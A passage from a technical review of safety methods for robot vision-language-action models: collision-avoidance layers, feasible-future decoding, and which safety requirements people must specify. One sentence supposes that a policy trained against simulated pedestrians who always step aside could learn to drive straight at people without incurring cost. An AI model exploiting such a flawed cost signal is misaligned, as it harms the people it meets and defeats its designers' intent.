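Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the system has found the right obstacle and enclosed all of it. Collisions still occurred in 22% to 31% of episodes, when the assumptions failed or the proof did not apply. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, the depth processing underestimated the obstacle's size, or a part of the arm that the safety layer did not protect hit something. The layer's corrections could also cause the same distribution shift that makes imitation fragile, by pushing the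 arm into positions that were rare in the training data, where the policy behaved erratically.

Better perception would not prevent every collision. In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested VLSA on other simulated tasks and gave it the exact positions of the obstacles, but 16% to 45% of the episodes with obstacles still included a collision. They had tuned the layer to complete as many tasks as possible without a collision, so a more cautious setting might have led to fewer collisions but also fewer completed tasks.

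Their alternative is a small network trained in simulation to follow the VLA model's planned path while detouring around obstacles or waiting for them to pass. On a real arm, it reduced collision rates from 73–100% to 20–40%, with 15 trials for each combination of task and obstacle type. The system located obstacles by printed markers attached to them, so these trials did not test whether it can avoid unmarked obstacles such as pedestrians.

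### Safe moves that lead nowhere

A layer that checks only the next movement can steer a robot into a place from which it can't finish its task. Nguyen and colleagues call an action of this kind a safe dead end. Their method, feasible-future decoding, leaves the VLA model's weights unchanged and reconsiders its choice of action. In the simplest case, the ideal probability of choosing action $a$ is

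$$q(a)\propto\pi_\theta(a)\,Z(a)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the model's own probability for the action and $Z(a)$ is the chance that the model would then complete the task safely. If the model gives one action a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, but their chances of safe completion are 0.1 and 0.8, the products are 0.06 and 0.24. The ideal rule then prefers the second action by four to one.

The robot can't calculate $Z$ while it is moving, so the practical version uses the robot's recent history instead. If the model repeats a move that has just failed or led to a collision, a program compares that move with about a dozen alternatives and may substitute one. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on SafeVLA's three tasks with both the task-trained and the safety-trained models. Safety cost fell by 1.9% to 57.5%, and success fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. A rule based only on the next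 move cut safety cost by 36% to 88%, but also cut success by up to 20 percentage points, partly because runs ended sooner.

A robot's actual movement can differ from its command. For example, a robot commanded to move 20 centimetres may travel only 15. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues slightly disturbed the size of the robot's movements and ran the method with and without a record of what the previous command had actually done. The average cost was 3.64 with the record and 4.03 without it, a 9.7% reduction, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Without disturbances, the estimates favoured leaving the record out. The share of runs that finished with no violation was 28.9% with the record and 28.5% without. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the added safety benefit as uncertain.

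The experiment is relevant because its feedback comes from the robot itself during execution, but the method relied on the simulator to report when an unsafe event had occurred. A physical robot would need sensors to detect such events, and a bumper detects a collision with a person only after it has happened.

### What people still have to specify

All of these systems rely on people to decide what counts as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues listed the hazards, Tayal and Nambi weighted the safety questions, and Hu and colleagues told their model what kind of obstacle to look for. Language models can extend such lists to some degree. GPT-4 reviewed simulated runs for Zhang and colleagues and proposed five further hazards, such as getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA had a far lower safety cost than FLaRe on these too, but over 95% of the new events fell under the original five hazards, so the test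 provides little evidence about new kinds of harm.

How much human input a requirement needs, and when, depends on whether a sensor can measure it:

| Requirement | What a program can measure | What people must supply | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Distance and touch | Which objects or people the robot must not touch | Before deployment |
| Clearance | Distance and speed | The minimum distance and how it varies | Before deployment |
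| Comfort | Only substitutes, such as distance | Judgements from people who have met the robot | Before deployment, with later checks |
| Local custom | Whether the robot follows a stated rule | The rule, or examples from the place | Before deployment in each place |
| A changed wish | Nothing until someone expresses it | The new instruction | While the robot is working |

These methods work well for contact and clearance. Once engineers have set the limits, a program can enforce them faster and more consistently than a person. The limits may be hard to choose, however, because the acceptable distance depends on context.

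Comfort and custom are harder to handle, but they don't require a supervisor for every trip. Engineers could combine offline preferences with constrained training by asking people to rate encounters with the robot, training a cost function on the ratings, and limiting that cost when they train the robot. The cost function would miss whatever the ratings didn't cover, and a robot moved from a hospital to a railway station would probably need new ratings.

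Simulation can't easily fill those gaps, because the realism of simulated people depends on the rules that control them. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, the moving obstacles crossed the arm's path at a constant speed and did not react to the arm. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a policy can learn to drive straight at people without incurring a cost. Neither a limit on cost nor a map of safe states would reveal the mistake, because the robot would not hit anyone until it met someone who stood still.

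Only one requirement in the table, a changed wish, needs human input at run time by definition. A resident may want the robot to stay out of a room it could enter an hour ago because a baby has just fallen asleep there. No sensor can detect that wish in advance. But the request need not be an emergency correction, and a delay of a few seconds would usually do no harm. A system like the language filter could accept the new rule from the resident, and a program could then enforce it.
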